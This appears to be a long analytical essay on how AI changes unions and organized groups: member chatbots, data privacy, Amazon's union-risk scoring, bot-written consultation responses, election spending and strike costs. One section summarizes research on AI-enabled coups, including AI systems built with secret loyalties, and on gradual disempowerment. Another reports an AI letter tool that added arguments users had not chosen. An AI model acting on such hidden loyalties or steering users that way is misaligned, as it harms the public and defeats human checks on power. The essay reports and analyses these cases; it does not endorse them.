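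Australia's shift from group action to individual claims began at least ten years ago, so AI did not start it, but the shift has sped up over the last three years. This should worry unions not only because they lose members, but also because a tribunal with so many individual claims has less time for cases that affect a whole industry. The extra claims also make all applicants wait longer, even though each one gains from filing.

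Long waits for hearings may also give people a reason to join a union. Parsons said some British claims might not be heard until 2030 or later. A worker can draft a claim for free in ten minutes and then wait years for a hearing, while a union representative who knows the manager might settle the matter within a week. British teachers' unions also send someone to internal hearings, which an AI company can't do.

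Information is easier to replace, because a member can upload a contract to any assistant and ask about overtime. A chatbot that only explains the contract is therefore a weak incentive. Local 1-2's grievance records are harder to copy, because no outside company has them. Ai-jen Poo, president of the domestic workers' association, accepts that anybody can get information and told Anthropic that the purpose of Ask Aya is to lead workers "to each other". Counting how many users later attend a meeting or join a campaign could show whether it does.

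AI assistants may draw workers away from unions faster than YTK, the cheaper Finnish unemployment fund, did. YTK grew slowly, which may suggest that members rarely leave a union over one service, but it had to persuade people to sign up and pay. Many workers already have an AI assistant on their phone. The assistants are most likely to affect new workers who get their first answer about holiday pay from one and never speak to a union representative.

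### Whether headquarters still needs chapters

A union steward who explains the holiday rules to a new colleague also learns the colleague's name and hears about other problems at work. If a chatbot explains the rules instead, the colleague gets help sooner, but the two may never meet. Over time, stewards could have less to do, and headquarters could deal with members directly.

*Doing Our Part to Fuel Organizing Right Now* (Haro, 2025) describes a dashboard for the Workers Lab's chatbot. A union's leaders can use it to write and change the answers members receive, so that everyone gets the same ones, and to see which problems are coming up and who has them. Consistent answers are useful, especially where stewards have been getting the contract wrong. But the leaders also gain control over what members hear and learn about problems before the stewards do, which would strengthen the advantage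 of officials that worried Michels.

The designers could also send that information to the chapters. If 30 nurses at one hospital ask about missed breaks in a week, the system could alert the hospital's steward, who could call a meeting. Dillon describes the Utility Workers' tools as "not replacements for stewards", and the union's chatbots pass complicated questions on to a steward. A contract chatbot that does this reliably might bring stewards more of the cases that need them.

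The domestic workers' association has gone furthest in putting members in charge. Nannies, cleaners and home care workers each elect a council, and an AI working group drawn from the councils meets the product team every month. Before building anything, the association asked 1,000 workers which problem it should solve. Its board consists of elected domestic workers. Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance’s Use of AI* (2026) quotes the association's strategy chief saying the association would stop building AI products if workers collectively decided against them. Bridgespan did not help make the tool, but its account relies on the association's own staff.

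These members can control the assistant without ever meeting in a chapter, so elected control does not ensure that local chapters stay active. When a question goes beyond what Ask Aya should answer, it refers the user to a lawyer, a local affiliate or the association's central staff. If most users end up with the central staff, the tool will have strengthened the centre more than the affiliates. The association has not published how many users go to each.

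Control over money protects the local chapters of American unions for now. They do about 72% of all union spending, by Blanc's figures, and control most of the assets, so a national president who wanted to replace them with software would have to persuade them to pay for it. Associations whose members pay the national office directly could let their chapters decline, keep their dues income, and save the cost of supporting the chapters.

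A drop in the number of stewards or contested elections would be an early sign of trouble. Unions already have this information and could compare locals that adopted a chatbot early with those that waited.

### Who can see the members' data

An assistant that answers questions about work collects a list of who is unhappy and why, which employers would find useful. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports accusations, based on a document from a court case, that Amazon uses AI to rank workers by how likely they are to unionize. A leak from a union's chatbot could give an employer better information than a prediction, because workers would have typed it themselves.

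Unions and associations have tried several ways to protect their data. For Ask Aya, Anthropic agreed to keep none of the data, and the association deletes conversations after seven days and avoids collecting details such as immigration status. PCS chose services that promise not to train models on its chats. Prospect allows only Copilot, so that its data stays in the union's own cloud storage. UNITE HERE's contract search uses a locally run model, so it doesn't send the contracts to an AI company.

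Most of these measures depend on a vendor keeping a promise that a union would struggle to check. Deletion is more dependable, because neither a hacker nor a court can obtain a conversation that no longer exists. But Laura Liibbe, who directs the product at the domestic workers' association, told Anthropic that deleting conversations makes it harder to assess what the tool achieves. The association keeps anonymous summaries instead. These can show that many nannies are asking about unpaid overtime, but an organizer cannot use them to call the nannies back.

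The Workers Lab's dashboard does the opposite. It is useful to organizers because it shows who is affected. That may be reasonable for members with a strong contract who have little to fear from being identified, but it would be much riskier in a workplace that has no union yet, where the employer might fire the first people to ask about one.

Leaks can also happen inside a union. TUC Digital Lab warns that an assistant connected to badly organized files may show people information they aren't allowed to see, such as a colleague's disciplinary case. Most unions lack the specialists to prevent this. A federation could hire a few and run one secure system for all its chapters, which would probably be safer than 500 volunteer secretaries each choosing an app. But one successful attack on that system would expose the members of every chapter.

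## Reports of AI used against or in place of mass organizations

A union with a good chatbot still has to persuade people to join, pay dues and attend meetings. A rival organization staffed by AI agents needs neither selective incentives nor chapters, because it has no members to persuade and its agents never free-ride. Once one agent can do a job, its manager can run a thousand copies and pay only for the computing power, whereas a union has to find and train each new representative.

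*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to an extreme case, the seizure of a country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse, resign or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person, or a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt. A few people could also keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's.

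Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and institutions can then press for rules that weaken it further. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

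These arguments may overstate how much an ordinary company gains. Companies already solve their own free-rider problem by paying wages, a selective incentive because only people who do the work get them. An internet provider's staff would rarely refuse to write a submission in favour of a $3 charge. Replacing them with agents would save money, but the provider was already much better organized than its customers. Obedient AI matters more for work that many employees would refuse or report, such as forging letters from the public.

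The obedience of AI systems can also harm the people who rely on it. A thousand copies of one model may all misread an instruction in the same way, while at least one of a thousand employees would probably object. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, but that would not stop a lobbying campaign, because lobbying is legal.

People can use AI to defend their own interests, but equal savings on both sides leave the odds in the contest model unchanged. Using AI this way therefore helps a dispersed group mainly if its members also join together.

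### What teams of agents have managed

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians had spent decades on the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by company staff completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

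The agents' record on everyday research is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

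An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks would complete five in a row, each depending on the last, about 2% of the time. In practice a person would step in after a failure, so an organization that relies on agents still needs people who can recognize when an agent has failed.

AI agents also cost money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $530,000 over a working year. That would pay for five staff at the hypothetical union local, where each costs $100,000. A local with 5,000 members could not afford that much AI for even one person, while a company with $50 million at stake could afford it for several. A campaign probably needs much less computing than AI research does, though.

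The mathematical result applies best to work that can be divided into pieces and checked. An AI-staffed company could have agents read 15,000 pages of a regulator's records and find every inconsistency in its opponents' evidence. The result applies less well to campaign arguments, because a campaign manager may wait months to learn whether an argument worked, and the other side will answer it. In mathematics, a computer checks each step, and nobody is trying to make the proof fail.

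Bargaining is even less like a proof. An agent could calculate the cost of every offer within seconds, but the owners have to decide what they will accept and judge whether the workers really would strike. OpenAI's success rates differ threefold between two kinds of technical work, so they are a poor guide to how well agents would negotiate. The rates also doubled in seven months, so any limit inferred from them could soon be out of date.

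### Amazon and the Delta warehouse

Amazon's dispute with Unifor, a large Canadian union, is a much more detailed example of a unified opponent. Unifor began organizing the YVR2 warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, in June 2023. *Amazon goes to court to fight landmark B.C. union ruling* (Sagan, 2025) reports that in May 2024 the union accused Amazon of intimidating workers and of hiring unneeded staff to defeat the campaign. Extra hiring can do this because a union needs support from a certain share of the workforce, so it needs more supporters as the workforce grows.

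Amazon denied the accusations, but in July 2025 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board sided with Unifor. It gave the union the right to represent hundreds of workers without winning a vote, and ordered Amazon to let the union meet them during paid hours. Amazon asked the board to reconsider and lost. In September it took the case to the province's Supreme Court, arguing that the workers had not had the chance to make an informed decision.

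The Delta workers elected a bargaining committee, and talks began in October 2025. Unifor also complained that Amazon had given a pay rise to other staff in the area but not to the newly unionized workers. The board ruled for the union in February 2026, and Amazon raised the Delta workers' pay.

In its other complaints, Unifor wanted to use four internal Amazon documents as evidence of hostility to unions. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reports that Amazon sorts its sites into tiers by how likely union activity is. In tier 1, which included Delta, organizing already seems to be well under way. In tier 2, Amazon has noticed possible early signs, such as a burst of negative comments on its staff feedback system or on Reddit.

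Amazon also used the documents to train managers. It told them to identify "informal leaders", employees their co-workers listen to, and to talk to them often in the hope that they would volunteer information. It also told managers to remind staff that everyone would have to pay dues if the union won. But it told them not to threaten, interrogate or spy on staff, or promise them changes.

The board ruled in May 2026 that Unifor could not use the documents, because its original complaints had not mentioned training. The board did not decide whether the training was lawful. Amazon says it has followed the law.

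The scoring system became widely known that autumn. Novara Media, citing a document from the same dispute, reports that Amazon calls it Atlas and scores each warehouse between 100 and 900. A lower score means Amazon thinks union activity is more likely. Sixteen warehouses were in the top of five tiers, two of them in Britain and the rest in the United States and Canada. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that Amazon says the model uses "hundreds of data points".

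Amazon denies using Atlas to counter unions. It says Atlas scores buildings, not people, and does not track any employee's opinions or union membership, and that the scores show where staff need more support. The description of Atlas supports the claim about buildings. But the advice about informal leaders concerns individuals, whom managers were to find by talking to people rather than by consulting a score.

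It is unclear how much Atlas relies on AI. The passages Novara Media quotes call it a "labour risk framework", while Rosenblum and the British union GMB describe it as AI. An ordinary statistical model could produce such a score. Language models would help with one part of the job, reading thousands of comments to find out where people are angry.

The Delta rating is also weak evidence that Atlas can predict organizing, since Unifor had been organizing there for years. A more useful prediction would be about a warehouse where nobody had yet contacted a union. Such an early warning could badly damage a federation, because a chapter is easiest to stop when only a few workers have discussed it. Amazon might also respond by fixing the problems workers were complaining about. The workers would then benefit from the threat of a union without having one, as employees of non-union firms apparently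 did before right-to-work laws.

Whatever Atlas contributed, the Delta workers still got their union, which the board granted without a vote because of Amazon's conduct during the campaign. By June 2026, Unifor and Amazon had bargained for about eight months without agreeing on a contract. Unifor wanted an arbitrator to settle the terms, and Amazon wanted to go back to bargaining. Rosenblum writes that Amazon has stalled bargaining for four and a half years at the Staten Island warehouse where workers voted for a union in 2022.

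In January 2025 Amazon announced that it would close all seven of its warehouses in Quebec, cutting 1,800 jobs, after workers at one of them had unionized. The company said the two were unrelated. Amazon's strongest moves in Canada (a court challenge, slow bargaining and the closures, whatever their motive) required a single management with authority over every site and enough money to wait, but not AI.

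Other employers have monitored organizing. In July 2026 EPIC, an American privacy group, and the National Institute for Workers' Rights published examples. The grocery chain Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, tracked signs of possible unionization, including employees' loyalty, their racial identity, and reports of safety violations. HelloFresh, which delivers meal kits, used AI tools to watch workers' social media posts. Consultants compiled files on hospital employees that covered their families and finances, and labelled some employees "lazy" or "money-oriented".

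The examples come from press reports, at least one from 2020, and only the HelloFresh example clearly involves AI. EPIC expects AI to make such methods cheaper and more effective. That seems likely, since a consultant could now compile in minutes a file that once took days, but the examples do not measure either effect.

### Imitating a crowd

An organization without members can also try to appear to have them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that public officials in Ohio and other states have been receiving apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy and supporting fossil fuels. Some use the names of real people who never authorized them, and others use the names of people who do not exist. Campaigners for clean energy and open government complain that Ohio's regulators have done little about the problem.

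The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) does not link the Ohio comments to AI, and forgery on this scale is older than language models. American regulators received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) attributes most of them to a bot farm, an operation that runs many automated accounts.

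The clearest British case began in October 2023, when the government consulted the public on plans to restrict smoking and vaping. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) states that officials received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 of them as the work of bots. Many were duplicates that came in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. They also contained combinations of answers that a person filling in the form by hand could not have produced.

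Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, all but two of the bot responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Of the responses they kept, 79.6% were in favour. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) presents the study as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation.

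Newspapers called the bots AI, but the study does not identify the technology or the sender. The government refused to release the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification. The bots only ticked boxes, which a simple script could do.

The attempt failed because it was crude, and the government went ahead with a ban. The form had 27 boxes for written comments of up to 300 words each, and the bots left them all empty. A current language model could fill every box with different text for each invented person, up to about 8,000 words per response, and a more careful sender would spread the responses over many addresses. Maani told The Guardian that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

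### A company that writes letters for its customers

A campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris International is harder to classify. In 2026 the European Commission invited comments on stricter rules for tobacco and nicotine products. The company put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code that people could scan with their phones. The code led to an AI tool that asked customers a few questions and wrote a first-person response for them to send.

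*Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the French anti-smoking group National Committee Against Smoking, describes how the AI tool steered people. The tool offered 11 "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, it added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. The company's name appeared only in small print. The report relies on an investigation by the Dutch broadcasters NOS and KRO-NCRV.

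The broadcasters ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through software that detects AI writing. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that 35% of them appeared to be entirely AI-written, including 71% of the 786 Dutch responses. Such software makes mistakes, and some people may have used their own AI assistants. Excluding the responses flagged as AI-written would still leave more than 40,000, and similar consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000.

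Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. This is a reasonable point, because the people who scanned the code were real and many probably did oppose the rules. Unions and charities also give supporters letters to sign. But union members can vote out the leaders who write their letters, while the tobacco customers had no such control over the company whose AI tool drafted theirs.

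The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris, ruling that the letters promoted its products and so broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. That remedy would not apply to an internet provider or a landlord, because neither is banned from advertising.

Companies collected letters long before they had AI to write them. Bot Mutiny notes that nearly all the responses to a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging came from organized campaigns. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) found that many vapers had copied an industry template. *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (Irish Times, 2024) reports an allegation that a company rewarded people for taking part in a consultation, which would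 have been a selective incentive.

| Consultation | Responses examined | Share from campaigns, bots or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, cigarette packaging, 2012 | 668,433 | 99.6% came from campaigns |
| Australia, vaping rules, 2023 | Individual vapers' responses | 26% used an industry template |
| Britain, smoking and vaping, 2023 | 118,756 | 76% came from bots |
| European Union, tobacco rules, 2026 | Over 65,000 | 35% appeared AI-written |

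The shares are not comparable because each row counts something different. AI has not obviously increased the number of organized responses, but it has made them harder to recognize. An official can easily spot 10,000 copies of one template, but a language model can write a different letter for each customer.

### AI in the 2026 election

Spending on AI-generated election ads in the United States has grown more than 3,000-fold since 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That implies spending of about $60,000 or less in 2024, so the earlier count may have missed a lot. About 90% of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Both parties could buy the same tools, so the gap probably reflects a choice about whether to use them.

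Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one that showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 videos researchers had found by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI.

Campaigns paid the $187 million to show the advertisements, not to make them, so AI has not removed the expense of reaching an audience.

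### What a letter proves when it costs nothing

A legislator who receives 5,000 letters learns something only if that many letters would be less likely to arrive when few people care. Suppose the legislator initially sees a 50% chance that voters strongly oppose a bill. Suppose also that 5,000 handwritten letters would arrive in 80% of cases where opposition is strong and 10% of cases where it is weak. Once the letters arrive, the chance that opposition is strong rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

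Now suppose that any interested company can produce the same letters at will, so they arrive in 90% of cases where opposition is strong and 70% of cases where it is weak. The same 5,000 letters then raise the chance that opposition is strong only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. Honest writers lose as much influence as the forgers.

Legislators cannot easily tell AI-written emails from human ones by the quality of the writing. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model that writes much worse than current ones. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that the response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'.

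Membership should lose less of its value. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that a signal can be informative when people who have a quality can send it more easily than people who only pretend to have it. An association with 10,000 real members already collects their dues. To invent 10,000 members at $14 a year each, a company would have to pay $140,000 a year.

Someone with $50 million at stake could easily pay $140,000 in dues, so dues alone are almost no evidence that the members are real. It would be much harder to fake 10,000 separate people with addresses and bank accounts, organized in 200 chapters whose members turn up when a legislator visits. Verification makes the membership count credible, and chapters make it easier to verify than a mailing list of five million names.

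As Olson noted, people who join for the benefits may not support the campaign, so even a verified membership does not prove that members support a law. An association could provide better evidence by holding a ballot on the demand and publishing the turnout, or by counting the members who gave up an evening for the campaign.

### How officials respond

Labour boards already verify a union's support by checking signed membership cards or holding a secret ballot, so sending them more letters doesn't help the union. Unifor's complaint about extra hiring shows that an employer can still undermine a verified count by enlarging the workforce against which the board measures it.

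The evidence from the British vaping consultation is weaker. Officials used software to sort the written comments of 27,025 individuals and reviewed samples, but went through the responses of 896 organizations by hand. Organizations therefore got closer attention, though perhaps only because there were fewer of them. They included shops and companies, and nothing suggests that officials asked how many members any of them had.

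Officials who distrust a set of letters may put less weight on all of them. Three Dutch members of parliament, Synhaeve, Oosterhuis and Krul (2026), proposed in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* that their government press the Commission to look critically at responses from the Philip Morris tool. The Commission later published a summary of a separate questionnaire on the same rules. Beckett, in *A story of two consultations*, complains that the Commission ignored the 82,087 free-text comments. Beckett writes for a website that favours vaping, and the Commission may have left the comments out only because they belonged to a different exercise. If the Commission did discount them, it also discounted the comments of thousands of people who wrote their own.

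American agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments make the same argument. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the federal government, explain that the law concerns the substance of each distinct argument. Comments on the government's main website for new rules rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and a few heavily publicized proposals attract most of them. When an association deals with such an agency, the facts its members can supply are more useful than the number of members who write in. For example, one nurse's record of missed breaks may have more influence than a thousand letters about them.

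None of these officials has said that a verified, dues-paying member should count for more than an anonymous letter. The question is at least open in Washington. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

Stricter checks would also keep some real people out. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier against bots makes it harder for the public to take part. A tenant, for example, may not want to give a name that the landlord could later read. Associations could help by letting an independent auditor confirm how many members they have, where those members live and how they voted, without giving anyone the membership list.

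## What organized people can still withhold

A verified membership count shows an opponent how many people object, but it does not harm the opponent. Organized people have power over a company or a government only if they can hold back something it needs. They can stop working, vote for somebody else, refuse permission, stop buying or keep their data to themselves. AI affects each of these differently.

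### How AI changes the cost of a strike

Suppose a company processes claims for insurers, who pay it by the claim. It takes in $1 million a day and pays 1,000 claims handlers $300 a day each. If they all strike, the company loses $1 million in income and saves $300,000 in wages each day, a net loss of $700,000.

AI then takes over half the work, and the company cuts its staff to 500. If AI handles half of the claims from start to finish, the company can still process those claims during a strike. It loses $500,000 a day in income and saves $150,000 in wages, so a strike costs it $350,000 a day, half as much as before. But if a person still has to approve every claim, a strike stops all of them. The company then loses the full $1 million a day and saves only $150,000, so a strike costs it $850,000 a day.

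| Share of the work AI does | Staff | Daily cost of a strike if AI handles whole claims | Daily cost if every claim needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| 50% | 500 | $350,000 | $850,000 |
| 90% | 100 | $70,000 | $970,000 |

The figures leave out the cost of the AI and assume that the insurers take late claims elsewhere. In the last column, the remaining 100 people are in a very strong position. A strike fund that could support 1,000 people for a week could support these 100 for ten weeks. But they would lose all of this power if AI could approve claims too.

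Their strength also does little for the 900 people who have lost their jobs, unless the union uses it to win them severance pay. Helping workers at other companies is harder. Since 1947, federal law has mostly barred American unions from striking to pressure an employer with whom they have no dispute.

Swedish law allows sympathy strikes. When mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops struck in October 2023 to get a collective agreement, dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars and postal workers stopped delivering its licence plates. Two years later, Tesla still had not signed. It had brought in other mechanics and, like Amazon in its dispute with Unifor, could wait.

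### Strikes over technology since 2023

The best-known recent strikes over technology took place before AI could do most of the strikers' work, so we can learn more from them about the first row of the table than about the others.

About 11,500 film and television writers struck for nearly five months in 2023. Under the contract they won, a studio cannot make a writer use AI, and AI-written text cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay. The writers did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts. The chatbots of 2023 could not write a series worth filming, so the studios had no substitute for the writers. A union making the same demands now would probably have a harder time.

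About 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. In January 2025, without a second strike, they also won terms that rule out fully automated terminals and link some new equipment to extra jobs. The ports resemble the last column of the table, because a fairly small workforce can stop nearly all the cargo. Politics also helped, since President Biden declined to order the dockworkers back to work and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported them on automation.

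Nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City struck in January 2026, some of them for about six weeks. The main issues were staffing, pay and health benefits, though the settlements also included some safeguards on AI. The hospitals stayed open by hiring temporary nurses. Employers could replace strikers long before AI, but the high cost of replacing these nurses protected them.

One small dispute did involve an attempt to replace organizing workers with AI. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, which relies on an account by a leader of the union drive, the National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff after they tried to unionize, then tried to use a chatbot instead. The association took the chatbot offline in 2023 after users complained that it gave dieting advice, but the staff had already lost their jobs. An employer that is willing to offer a worse service, or none, does not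 need AI to be as good as the people it replaces.

### AI clauses in union contracts

The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps a database of union contract terms on technology, including nearly 100 provisions on AI, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The wider collection draws on more than 175 of the over 500 agreements the Center reviewed (Kresge 2025, *Negotiating Tech*). These contracts are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common AI clauses are. The database probably misses many, since the NewsGuild, a union of journalists, alone counts 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*.

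The most consistent demand is notice before an employer introduces AI. UNITE HERE's agreements require hotels to notify the union and negotiate first, and to provide support such as severance pay to workers who lose their jobs. Staff at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won a similar right to notice and negotiation. These clauses give workers time to respond but do not make employers need their labor.

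The Associated Press agreed to a stronger contract clause, which allows generative AI in news production only with "the direct involvement and oversight of employees". This keeps a person working on every story, as in the last column of the table, so the staff can still stop the work. Such clauses can be enforced. Axios reports that unionized journalists at Politico took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools it had introduced without the union's permission, and that management dismantled the tools.

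Contracts expire, though. Suppose the claims handlers' contract kept all 1,000 of them at work while AI became able to handle 70% of claims. Once the contract no longer binds the company, a strike would cost it $300,000 a day in lost income but save it the same amount in wages, so the union would have to negotiate a renewal of the clause with a strike threat that has no net cost to the company.

A law would last longer than a union contract and cover the large majority of American workers who don't have one. The Economic Policy Institute, a union-aligned think tank, asks Congress in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* to strengthen bargaining rights through bills such as the PRO Act. Such bills would make contracts easier to win, but they would not by themselves make a strike more costly to an employer that can run without its staff.

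### Labour's share of income

If workers are losing bargaining power, their share of what the economy produces should fall, and it has. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had been 53.7% in the previous quarter and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

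These figures do not show that AI is to blame. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 happened more than a decade before ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who attributes the productivity gains behind the trend to ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) also lists globalization and weaker unions as causes.

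The latest drop, almost a point in one quarter, might be partly due to AI. But corporate profits rose 9% in the same quarter, and the share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, whatever the reason. The share is also an average across occupations, and bargaining power may be rising in some and falling in others. Roytburg reports that data centres are keeping the construction industry busy, so electricians may have more power to strike than they did before the AI boom.

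### Votes in the 2026 midterms

The law gives each adult citizen one vote, however little an employer needs that person's work. The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how voters behaved when AI companies and their investors spent heavily.

Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $27.9 million of spending by industry groups and $44.4 million by groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry's influence. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet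 lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $79 million, across 68 seats.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly while the safety groups "won big". The table lists some of the larger sums from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

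| Contest | Industry groups | Safety groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
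| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | – | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | – | Collins lost |

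Counts of the South Carolina money range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. In New York, the industry defeated Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

Party explains these results better than the candidates' positions on AI do. Democrats won by a very wide margin nationally. The four Democrats Gage lists as supported by Public First all won, but four of the five Republicans it supported lost. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their position on AI, these Republicans should have done better.

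The industry also avoided most close contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be accurate, since the first question allowed only one answer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford argued before the vote that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their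 use of voters' anxiety about it.

The safety groups were not mass organizations either. Public First depended on large donors, much as its opponent did. Guardrails Alliance came closest to having an organized membership. It draws on AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, which Olson had thought so weak. All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, but the national swing does not easily explain the defeat of the fifth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

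Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent and says it will continue into 2028. A federation that won in 2026 would have to persuade its members to pay and vote again.

### Permission to build

Local votes on data centres are better evidence that people can stop something the industry needs, because the measures were about the industry itself. Gage reports that 40 of 41 measures in ten states went against the industry; the exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that Edgewater, Florida, put a data-centre ban in its city charter, and that Perry, Ohio, set limits on large data-centre companies that seek tax breaks. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

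A ballot measure avoids much of the free-rider problem because voting takes little effort and the result binds people who stayed at home. But a company that one town rejects can offer jobs and tax revenue to the next. Towns would need some kind of federation to avoid undercutting each other.

Existing federations are divided over whether to withhold their labour. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, called for significant AI regulation at its 2026 convention. Its building unions, however, oppose a moratorium on data centres because they want the construction jobs. Members of these unions could slow the AI industry by refusing to build for it, but they also gain more from its growth than other union members do.

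### Boycotts and data strikes

People whose labour is easy to replace have sometimes asked the public to withhold purchases instead. In 1965, farmworkers in Delano, California, struck against grape growers, who kept harvesting with replacement workers. The farmworkers' union, led by Cesar Chavez, then asked the public to stop buying grapes. Strikers moved to cities across the United States and Canada, where local unions, churches and students helped them picket shops. In 1970, most of the growers signed contracts covering about 10,000 workers. But when these contracts expired in 1973, most growers signed with a rival union, and Chavez's union lost most of its members.

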